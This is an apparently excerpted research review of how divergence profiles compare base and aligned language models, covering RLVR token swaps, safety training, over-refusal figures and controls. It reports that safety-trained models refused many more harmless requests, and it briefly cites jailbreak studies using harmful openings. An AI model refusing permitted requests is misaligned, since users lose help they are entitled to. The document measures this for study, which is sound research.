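| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
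| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

In every case, swapping a tenth of the tokens or less was enough to produce or remove the whole gain. On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base model and SimpleRL scored just over one percentage point higher than SimpleRL alone, but with only 30 problems, that difference could easily be chance.

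The design of the experiment makes this result less surprising. If the RLVR model supplies the token wherever the two models clearly differ, and they nearly agree everywhere else, the mixture will be close to the RLVR model. For the same reason, RLVR text with base tokens at all the divergent positions is close to base text.

The swaps still show that any remaining differences below the threshold contributed little to accuracy. Many tiny differences could in principle have added up, as they can when a model has a small chance of refusing at each token. Even with a total variation distance of only 0.001 at each position, two models would choose different tokens three or four times in 3,600 on average.

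The swap experiments also provide better evidence about position than the divergence profile does. The first few swaps improved accuracy measurably, and accuracy kept rising steadily as the limit on swaps increased. The limit always allows the earliest swaps first, so if the opening decided everything, accuracy would have jumped after a few swaps and then leveled off. When the swaps went in the other direction, accuracy fell almost as steadily. In Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, by contrast, strong protection on five opening tokens preserved most of a model's safety.

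As with nudging, the base model wrote more than 90 percent of the mixed responses, but only after prefixes that contained the other model's choices. It can evidently do much of the reasoning when steered, but without steering it solves 8 percent of the problems.

It is also unclear how much the loss of accuracy depends on the base model's preferences. The base tokens were mostly plausible, and some would look interchangeable to a human reader. Replacing the same tokens with the RLVR model's own second choices would show whether its reasoning is generally fragile at these points.

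The researchers then tried to use divergence to improve training. They multiplied each token's advantage by

$$w_t = 1 + s\Big(\sigma(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ estimates how much the latest update changed the prediction at position $t$, and $s$ sets the strength of the effect. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to tokens whose predictions changed a lot, and a negative $\alpha$ gives them less. Average accuracy on three competition tests was 42.5 percent with ordinary DAPO, 45.1 percent with a positive $\alpha$ and 44.9 percent with a negative one. Because opposite weightings helped equally, this experiment gives no reason to think that training should concentrate on the tokens that change most.

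### Is the difference still stylistic?

The three studies list rather different words:

| Study | Words where the trained model differs most |
|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO | function words, reasoning terms, some parts of equations |
| Li and colleagues | "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let", "alternatively" |
| *The Imitation Game*, SFT | "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm", "grid" |
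| *The Imitation Game*, GRPO | "count", "sum", "configuration", "operation", "determined" |

None of these looks much like the greetings and disclaimers of 2023. Li and colleagues still call the differences largely stylistic, because words such as "wait" carry no mathematical content. By contrast, *The Imitation Game* concludes that GRPO makes targeted changes to how the model reasons, while SFT also picks up the surface style of its training text.

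The word lists are too weak to support that contrast. "Sequence" and "algorithm" could be reasoning words as easily as "configuration", and GRPO's list also includes "real" and "original". "Count" and "sum" are common in the kind of problem the models were solving, so a fair comparison would have to account for how often they appear at unshifted positions. GRPO's list also covers only shifted tokens, which are 0.2 percent of all positions. Marginal tokens, where the first choice also changed, are about 24 times as common.

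*Sparse but Critical* shows that a list of frequent tokens can be misleading. "The" is one of the most frequent tokens at DAPO's divergent positions, largely because it is so common, yet at most of its occurrences the two models nearly agree. Whether they diverge seems to depend on what the word does at that point in the solution. For example, "The" could begin a sentence that restates the problem, where another model would have started to calculate.

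Numerals and operators dominated the positions with low divergence. This fits the older finding that content changes less than style, but training may still have changed which calculations the model does. After "3 × 68 =", a competent model will write 204 whether or not the problem called for that product. The choice to multiply came earlier, perhaps at an ordinary word such as "so" or "first".

For reasoning, then, whether a token is stylistic is a poor guide to whether it affects the answer. "Wait" has no mathematical content, but it can start a check that finds a mistake. In the swapping experiment, substituting about 30 base-model tokens per response, most of them plausible, was enough to remove SimpleRL's entire gain.

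SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model was unsure what to write. DAPO also changed many where the base model was confident, so RLVR does more than settle choices that the base model had left open. The base model was confident at most of the positions that changed little, though it was unsure at some of them.

### Safety training for models that reason first

Safety training can also act on the reasoning before an answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek reasoning models to assess a request, identify and explain any harmful purpose, refuse if necessary and offer a safer alternative. After a short round of SFT, they used GRPO with rewards for four things: recognising the danger while reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, keeping the two consistent, and still giving a useful answer.

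They wanted to do this without damaging the models' reasoning ability. If $g_s$ is the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning tasks, they replaced the safety gradient with

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning when the two gradients conflict, and changes nothing when they are compatible. For example, if $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 1)$, the new safety gradient is $(1, 0)$. In the 7B model, the rate of successful defence against one set of adversarial prompts rose from 53.2 to 98.4 percent, while the average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

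The KL profile is high throughout on harmful prompts and very low on general ones. It reflects only safety training, because the starting point was already a reasoning model. It lacks the early peak and fade that Qi and colleagues found, which fits the idea that differences persist late in a response when training also targets the later text. Sun and colleagues' rewards depend on both the reasoning and the answer, so a refusal in the first sentence doesn't determine the score.

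The new response format may also contribute. The original model didn't work through a request in this fixed order, so it might predict each new stage poorly even if the format made the text no safer. Sun and colleagues say only that the responses they measured were samples from a dataset, not who wrote them, and the profile can depend heavily on the writer.

Despite its low KL on general prompts, the safety-trained model also refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 4.7 percent of these on average, while the safety-trained model refused 47.7 percent, or 22.3 percent when its training included harmless examples meant to prevent this. Ordinary maths and coding prompts would include few such requests, so the average KL over those prompts could stay low even if the model refuses too many of them.

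*ShallowDefend*, whose models assess a request and record a decision before they reply, deals with attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. The study calls a model "unaligned" when it has only the system prompt asking for this format, and "aligned" after reinforcement learning. Both versions are built on ordinary chat models that had already had safety training. In the version whose reward checks only the decision and whether a reply follows, the results were:

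| Model | Original | With the prompt | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, safe responses | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, safe responses | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unnecessary refusals | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, unnecessary refusals | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |

The "aligned" and "unaligned" versions write in the same format, so format can't explain the peak in KL near the decision, though it might explain the high KL in Sun and colleagues' profile. The researchers also tried training on only the tokens up to the decision, and this was enough to change the replies. The same weights produce the decision and the reply, so this method can't change the decision alone. But together with the safe replies that followed when the researchers forced a refusal, this result is good evidence that the decision controls much of what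 comes next.

### Which parts of the pattern carry over?

Sparsity is the part of the pattern that carries over best, but only to RLVR, not to reasoning training in general. On mathematics, RLVR changes an even smaller share of positions than the alignment training of 2023 did, while SFT on reasoning text changes about the same share or a larger one.

The early peak partly carries over. The start of the response still stands out in both RLVR models and after SFT, but the later differences are too important to treat as minor. They recur at sentence openings, at the final answer or around an explicit decision, depending on how the model was trained and the format it must follow.

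The claim about style holds up worst. Many of the changed words are still connectives and other ordinary words with little content, but in a chain of reasoning such a word can determine which calculation the model does next. The swapping experiments show that a few dozen of these choices can make the difference between a base model's score and a reasoning model's. Finding such words among the changes is therefore a weaker reason to think the changes are superficial than it seemed in the assistants of 2023.

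## How well does a divergence profile measure the base behavior that remains?

Residual base behavior is what an aligned model still does as its base model would because training didn't change it. A divergence profile would measure this behavior only if training changed the model where divergence is high and left it unchanged where divergence is low.

A base model that agrees with the aligned model at position 200 may only be imitating the 199 tokens of the assistant's response already in its context.

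### A base model that imitates well

An idealised case shows how badly the inference can fail. Suppose that 1 percent of a base model's responses to some question come from the same distribution $P$ as the aligned model's responses, and the other 99 percent come from a different distribution $R$, such as lists of further questions. The base model's distribution over whole responses is then

$$Q(y) = 0.01\,P(y) + 0.99\,R(y)$$

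On its own, this base model answers like the assistant once in a hundred tries. If it reads an answer by the assistant, though, each token makes it more likely that this is one of those times. Suppose each token of the answer is three times as probable under $P$ as under $R$:

| Tokens already read | Probability that the text comes from $P$ | KL at the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.08 nats |
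| 5 | 71% | 0.21 nats |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.001 nats |

Training changed the whole response in 99 cases out of 100, even though the two models' predictions are almost identical after ten tokens. Low divergence after that point shows only that training didn't have to change how the base model continues an assistant's answer, not that the rest of the response is retained base behavior.

Real base models aren't exact mixtures like this one. But the example is close to what the superficial alignment hypothesis describes.

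*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* provides a real example of two models known to behave differently. It compares a small Qwen3 model with a "teacher", the same model with an instruction to refuse added to its prompt. The instruction changed the response from unsafe to safe for 77.5 percent of the harmful requests in one test. Yet on responses written without the instruction, the KL divergence between the two models peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after the 30th.

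In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had the ordinary model start a response and such a teacher finish it, then recorded how often the finished response was safe. This rate dropped sharply as the first part got longer, so the teacher increasingly followed the text it was given despite an explicit order to refuse. These experiments show that two models can agree late in a given text and still write very different responses of their own. They don't measure base behavior, because they change a prompt rather than a model's training.

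### Other texts and control pairs

A better test would keep the two models fixed and change the text they read:

| Text | What low divergence at late positions would suggest |
|---|---|
| Aligned model's answers | The base model can follow an assistant's answer |
| Base model's answers | The aligned model can follow the base model's answer, and may still write that way |
| Answers by a third model | Both models can follow an answer that neither wrote |
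| Ordinary documents | Training left general text prediction largely alone |

If the late divergence were low on the aligned model's answers but high on the base model's, the two models' agreement would depend on the assistant's prefix. Low late divergence on all four would be much better evidence that training had changed little at those positions.

None of the main studies of these profiles reports the full test as a central result, but several cover part of it. Qi, Panda and colleagues used harmful answers written by a third model. In one token-swapping experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, the base model wrote most of the text, but the swaps kept it close to what the RLVR model would have written.

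For ordinary documents, the best evidence comes from Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of pretraining text, with many language models. From the probability each model gave to each passage $x$, they estimated the KL between two models $p$ and $q$ as

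$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big]$$

and divided by the average length of a passage:

| Pair | Median KL, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Same model 1,000 training steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 |
| Model before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 |
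| Two models of the same type, such as Llama-2 | 0.95 |
| Two models picked at random | 2.2 |

Fine-tuned models were typically closer to their own base than to other models of the same type, which suggests that they keep much of its behavior on ordinary text. But pairs of models trained from different random seeds were even closer, although neither model came from the other. Agreement alone therefore can't show that an aligned model inherited its predictions from its base. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the seed pairs were small models trained on the Pile itself, while the fine-tuned pairs came from many families.

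The formula also can't detect a difference that is the same for every passage. If one model gave every passage a probability a thousand times lower than the other did, the variance would be zero and so would the estimated KL. And because the formula gives only one number for each pair of models, it can't show whether they differ more at early positions than at late ones.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, took published models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from five different seeds, and calculated the exact KL divergence between them at each of 4,662 tokens from the Pile. By the end of training, the models agreed most on frequent tokens, function words such as "the" and "of", and tokens that were nearly certain from the preceding text. Separately trained models evidently learn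 the same easy predictions, so agreement between an aligned model and its base on those tokens is weak evidence that any base behavior remains after alignment.

An unrelated base model could serve as a control if it had the same vocabulary and roughly the same ability. Suppose that at position 200 of an aligned model's answers, the KL from its own base is 0.10 nats. If the KL from the unrelated base is 0.12, the text accounts for nearly all of the aligned model's agreement with its own base. If it is 0.60, the aligned model probably inherited much of that agreement.

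The results on random seeds also strengthen the older finding that many of the largest differences between aligned and base models occur at connectives and other stylistic tokens. Models from different seeds disagreed more about content words than about function words, so the concentration on style is unlikely to be common to all pairs of models. The evidence is indirect, since the seed models were tiny by current standards and were compared on web text rather than answers.

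Low divergence can even come from a shared weakness. Early in training, the seed models became very similar because they all predicted tokens by overall frequency and largely ignored context. They then grew apart as they learned to use context, even though they were all getting better at prediction.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) has the sort of controls that a divergence profile needs. However, it compares the models' attention, which governs how they draw on earlier tokens, rather than their predictions, and two models can draw on the same words but predict different ones. Over 850 natural documents, agreement averaged 0.968 between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and 0.889 between different sizes in the same family. It was about 0.015 when the models were given different documents. The models also agreed less on generated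 text than on natural text, so agreement here also depends on who wrote the text.

Training can also change how a model processes unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their internal states at each of the first five tokens. When they translated the baking model's average difference into words, they got "Culinary" and "masterful". Removing the difference improved the models' performance on unrelated text, so it had been affecting their predictions. Mixing other data into the training mostly removed the effect, and the paper warns that such narrow models may be poor stand-ins for chat models.

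### Small differences over a long response

The part of a divergence profile that looks flat can contain most of the difference between two models. Suppose a response has 5 positions with a KL of 2 nats each and 400 positions with 0.05 nats each. The 5 large differences add up to 10 nats and the 400 small ones to 20, so the small ones make up two-thirds of the total, even though they would appear just above zero on an ordinary plot.

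If the aligned model wrote the text, this total equals, on average, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. A total of 20 nats over the later tokens means that, given the opening, the rest of a typical response is about 485 million times as probable under the aligned model as under the base model. Even if both models started from the aligned model's opening, they would rarely continue it the same way.

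The total is also a test of whether alignment only selects a format. In the idealised case above, the base model gives every assistant answer at least 1 percent of the probability the aligned model gives it, so the KL over a whole response can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however long the response is. A total of 30 nats would require assistant answers to make up at most one in ten trillion of the base model's responses. If the measured total keeps growing with length, a slight difference between the models throughout the response is more plausible.

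An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* works out how much the small differences could add up to in a token-swapping experiment. If swaps occur wherever the KL between the two models exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the KL from the mixture to the model that supplies the swapped tokens is at most

$$\varepsilon \times \text{the expected number of tokens not swapped}$$

With a threshold of 0.01 and 3,300 tokens left alone, the limit is 33 nats. For a base model and its RLVR version, the researchers expect the real total to be far lower. The limit is still too loose to show that the remaining differences are harmless. The better evidence is that the swaps recovered the RLVR model's accuracy.

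A large total KL divergence may not matter to a user, because it could be the sum of hundreds of slight preferences for one synonym over another. KL measures how easily the two models can be told apart, not how much their answers differ in meaning or safety.

How much a model seems to have changed also depends on whether one counts the changed positions or measures how large the changes are. The Qwen team compared two versions of a 7B maths model whose training differed in how far a token's probability could rise in a single update. The version with the stricter limit had more positions that were nearly unchanged, so by that count it kept more of the base model's behavior. But its largest differences were larger, and so was its average difference near the start of the response.

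### Position and token type

A high early peak might mean that training affects the start of a response regardless of the words, or that it affects certain words that happen to come first. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (May 2026) subtracts a position baseline from each token's average KL to tell these apart.

Suppose half the occurrences of "Here" are at position 1, where the average KL is 2 nats, and half are at position 50, where it is 0.2. The position baseline for "Here" is then 1.1 nats. If the average KL for "Here" itself is 1.5 nats, subtracting the baseline leaves 0.4.

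In the paper's data, the tokens with the highest KL included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly" and formatting marks, and for these the remainder was larger than the position baseline. This supports the idea that words that open a compliant answer have high KL for reasons beyond their position. But the chart covers only the ten tokens with the highest average KL, and a token can make the top ten because its remainder is large. The remainders must add up to zero over all occurrences of all tokens, so the chart can't show how much token type matters in general.

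The method can also miss the effect of training on a token that begins nearly every response. If every response began with "Sure", the average KL for "Sure" at position 1 would equal the average for that position, so its remainder there would be zero even if training had targeted only that word.

KL also depends only on the text before a token, so at a given position it is the same whichever token comes next. A high remainder for "Here" means that the models' predictions differ after the kinds of text that lead to "Here", but not necessarily that they differ on "Here" itself. Checking that would require comparing the probabilities the two models give to the word.

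These results compare a teacher and a student, so they aren't evidence about base and aligned models, but the method would work for them too. It would also be useful to compare the same word at different positions, such as "However" at the start of an answer and 200 tokens later. Fehlauer and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of a token's frequency, grammatical class and predictability, and that regression could also include position.

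### High divergence and safety

Any disturbance to a model, even random noise in its weights, raises its KL divergence from the original. Compressing a model to 8 bits per weight is meant to preserve its behavior, yet in Kishino and colleagues' data it changed models about as much as fine-tuning did (medians of 0.44 bits per byte for compression and 0.40 for fine-tuning). A late peak in a profile is therefore not evidence of safety, nor is a late trough evidence of danger.

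Liu, Sun and colleagues measured how much of the divergence was related to safety when the teacher was prompted to refuse. About 8 percent of the tokens accounted for 80 percent of the KL. They sorted these tokens by the two models' first choices, using word lists that a language model helped compile. For example, a change from "The" to "But" counted as a turn towards refusal, and a change from "make" to "check" as a turn towards examining the request. By this count, 71.0 percent of the high-KL tokens, with 51.7 percent of their KL, were unrelated to safety. At some of these tokens, both models had the same first choice but differed in confidence.

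So at least 41 percent of the total KL was irrelevant to safety, even though the two models differed only in an order to refuse. The classification is rough, because "But" can begin many kinds of sentence. Even if the classification is off by a fair amount, total KL is a poor measure of how much safer a model has become.

A profile is even weaker evidence if the model was trained to change it. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* uses self-distillation to reduce a model's KL from the safe teacher at every token, and reports that this KL is lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, especially over the early tokens. The lower KL shows that the training worked as designed, but showing that the model is safer requires other evidence. The same applies to Bach and colleagues' penalty, which pushes a model away from its base.

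Many forms of reinforcement learning penalise distance from the starting model, so low divergence may partly reflect the penalty. In *Sparse but Critical*, though, DAPO changed few token positions even without such a penalty, so the penalty isn't the main reason RLVR's changes are sparse.

### What behavioral tests add

The obvious alternative is to let the models write and judge the results. The self-distillation paper tried three prompts for its teacher and trained a separate set of small Qwen3 models with each one:

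| Teacher's prompt | Requests where the prompt made the teacher safe | Harmful responses after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.0% | 73.0% | 0.3% |
| Strict | 71.3% | 11.4% | 24.8% |
| Strictest | 77.5% | 5.1% | 23.5% |

The stricter prompts made the models much safer, but the models also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in one test, up from almost none. The paper says unnecessary refusals did not increase correspondingly, which seems inconsistent with these figures. However, the figures vary a lot between training sets, and the increase on a second test was only about 4 percentage points. A KL profile on harmful prompts couldn't have revealed the unnecessary refusals.

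Behavioral tests also have weaknesses, because they cover only the prompts someone thought to include and their scores depend on the judge. The paper acknowledges using the same classifier, Llama Guard, to filter some of the training data and to score the results, so a mistake by the classifier could affect both.

For residual base behavior, the most useful tests would have one model finish what the other began. Liu, Sun and colleagues did this in both directions with their teacher and student. Besides letting the teacher take over unsafe responses, they let the student take over safe ones, and found that longer safe openings led to safer endings. A similar experiment with a base model and its aligned version would have four conditions:

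| Opening by | Rest by | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | How the base model behaves on its own |
| Aligned model | Base model | How much the aligned opening accounts for |
| Base model | Aligned model | Whether training still has an effect partway through |
| Aligned model | Aligned model | How the aligned model behaves on its own |

The third condition is the most informative, especially when compared with the first. If both models continue the base model's openings in the same way, the aligned model has kept the base model's behavior after those openings. If the aligned model continues them differently, training changed its behavior at later positions too, even if a profile on aligned text is nearly flat there. Qi, Panda and colleagues ran something close to the second condition when they started a base model's response with a refusal phrase. Their test with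 harmful openings resembles the third, except that the base model didn't write the openings.

### Problems with the reference model

All of this assumes that the reference model is the aligned model's actual base, and that it was trained only to predict ordinary text. For many current models, at least one of these assumptions is doubtful.

Pretraining data may already contain a lot of assistant-style text. In the idealised case, if assistant answers made up half of the base model's responses instead of 1 percent, the largest possible KL would fall from 4.6 nats to 0.7. Alignment would then seem to have changed much less, even if the aligned model were exactly the same. The Qwen3 base models in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* write like assistants, which fits this concern but doesn't show what was in their training data. A researcher can at least publish some of the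 base model's answers, and compare the aligned model with an earlier pretraining checkpoint if the developer has released one.

Some base models, like the one in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, can't handle chat-formatted prompts. With such a model, a large KL at the first token may reflect unfamiliar chat markers rather than a difference in how the base and aligned models answer.

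*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) presents a method that could help measure the effect of the format. It gives one model the same text as a message from the assistant, the user or the system, and calculates the KL between the predictions at each position. Before this calculation, it removes special tokens, such as turn markers, from the predictions and rescales the remaining probabilities. As a control, it changes one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, for example "hospital" to "school". In a study of alignment, the same steps would show how much the format alone changes each model's predictions. However, the method takes the median over positions, so it would miss a large effect limited to the first few tokens.

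Sometimes the reference is the wrong model, as may have happened with Bach and colleagues' Llama pair. This error can be serious, because in Kishino and colleagues' data, two models of the same type were typically more than twice as far apart as a base model and its fine-tuned version. Kishino and colleagues identified parent models from records on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and they report that information about base models was sometimes incomplete.

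Outsiders can't get the base weights of closed models such as Claude. They can still test behavior, as Zhang and colleagues did when they gave Claude Sonnet 4 harmful openings to continue. An open base model from another family is a poor substitute because it would differ in far more than alignment. It would usually also have a different vocabulary, and Fehlauer and colleagues point out that token-level KL can't compare such models. Converting the predictions to words or bytes might solve the vocabulary problem, but it wouldn't remove the other differences between the models.

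Even with the right two models, the software can introduce differences. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models with different inference programs and found the first token at which their outputs differed. That token came much earlier on difficult tests, such as graduate-level science questions. The underlying probabilities may have differed only slightly, since one changed token can alter everything after it. But a late profile consists of small differences, so both models should run on the same software with the same numerical precision.

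### Comparing the studies

The main studies differ in almost every choice that affects a profile:

| Study | Model pair | Text | Measure | What declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Three 7B base models and their assistants | Assistants' greedy answers | Base rank, KL | Both, after the first few tokens |
| Qi, Panda and colleagues | Llama and Gemma models, base and aligned | Harmful answers by a third model | KL | KL, after the first few tokens |
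| *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* | Safe and unsafe Llama-2 models | Unsafe model's answers | KL, top-10 overlap | KL, while overlap rose |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR models | RLVR models' sampled solutions | JS | JS, until a slight rise at the end |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5B base model and 32B reasoning model | 32B model's greedy answers | Different first choices | Their share, before it rose to about 30% |
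| Sun and colleagues | Reasoning model before and after safety training | Sampled responses, writer not stated | KL | Nothing on harmful prompts |
| *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Small Qwen3 model with and without an order to refuse | Responses written without the order | KL, average of both orders | KL, after the first 10 to 30 tokens |

Only Lin and colleagues; Qi, Panda and colleagues; and the Qwen team compare a pretrained model directly with a model trained from it. Each group uses a different kind of text, so their numbers can't be ranked against one another.

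The shape of the curve is more consistent. The difference fell after the opening whether the text came from an aligned model, an unsafe model or a third model, so the early peak isn't limited to the aligned model's own answers. The pattern also fits the view that both models tend to follow whatever text they are given.

A study that uses a profile for this purpose should report:

- the exact versions of both models, and how the researchers know that one came from the other
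- what is known about assistant-style text in the base model's pretraining, with examples of its own answers
- the prompt format each model received
- who wrote the text, how they sampled it, and how many responses reached each position
- the measure, the order of the models if it is KL, and any truncation
- the software and numerical precision
- the total over whole responses as well as the curve
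- results for an unrelated base model on the same text, and for the main pair on at least one other kind of text
- separate results for the same types of token at early and late positions
- whether training directly rewarded or penalised the divergence
- what each model does when it writes its own response, and when it continues the other's
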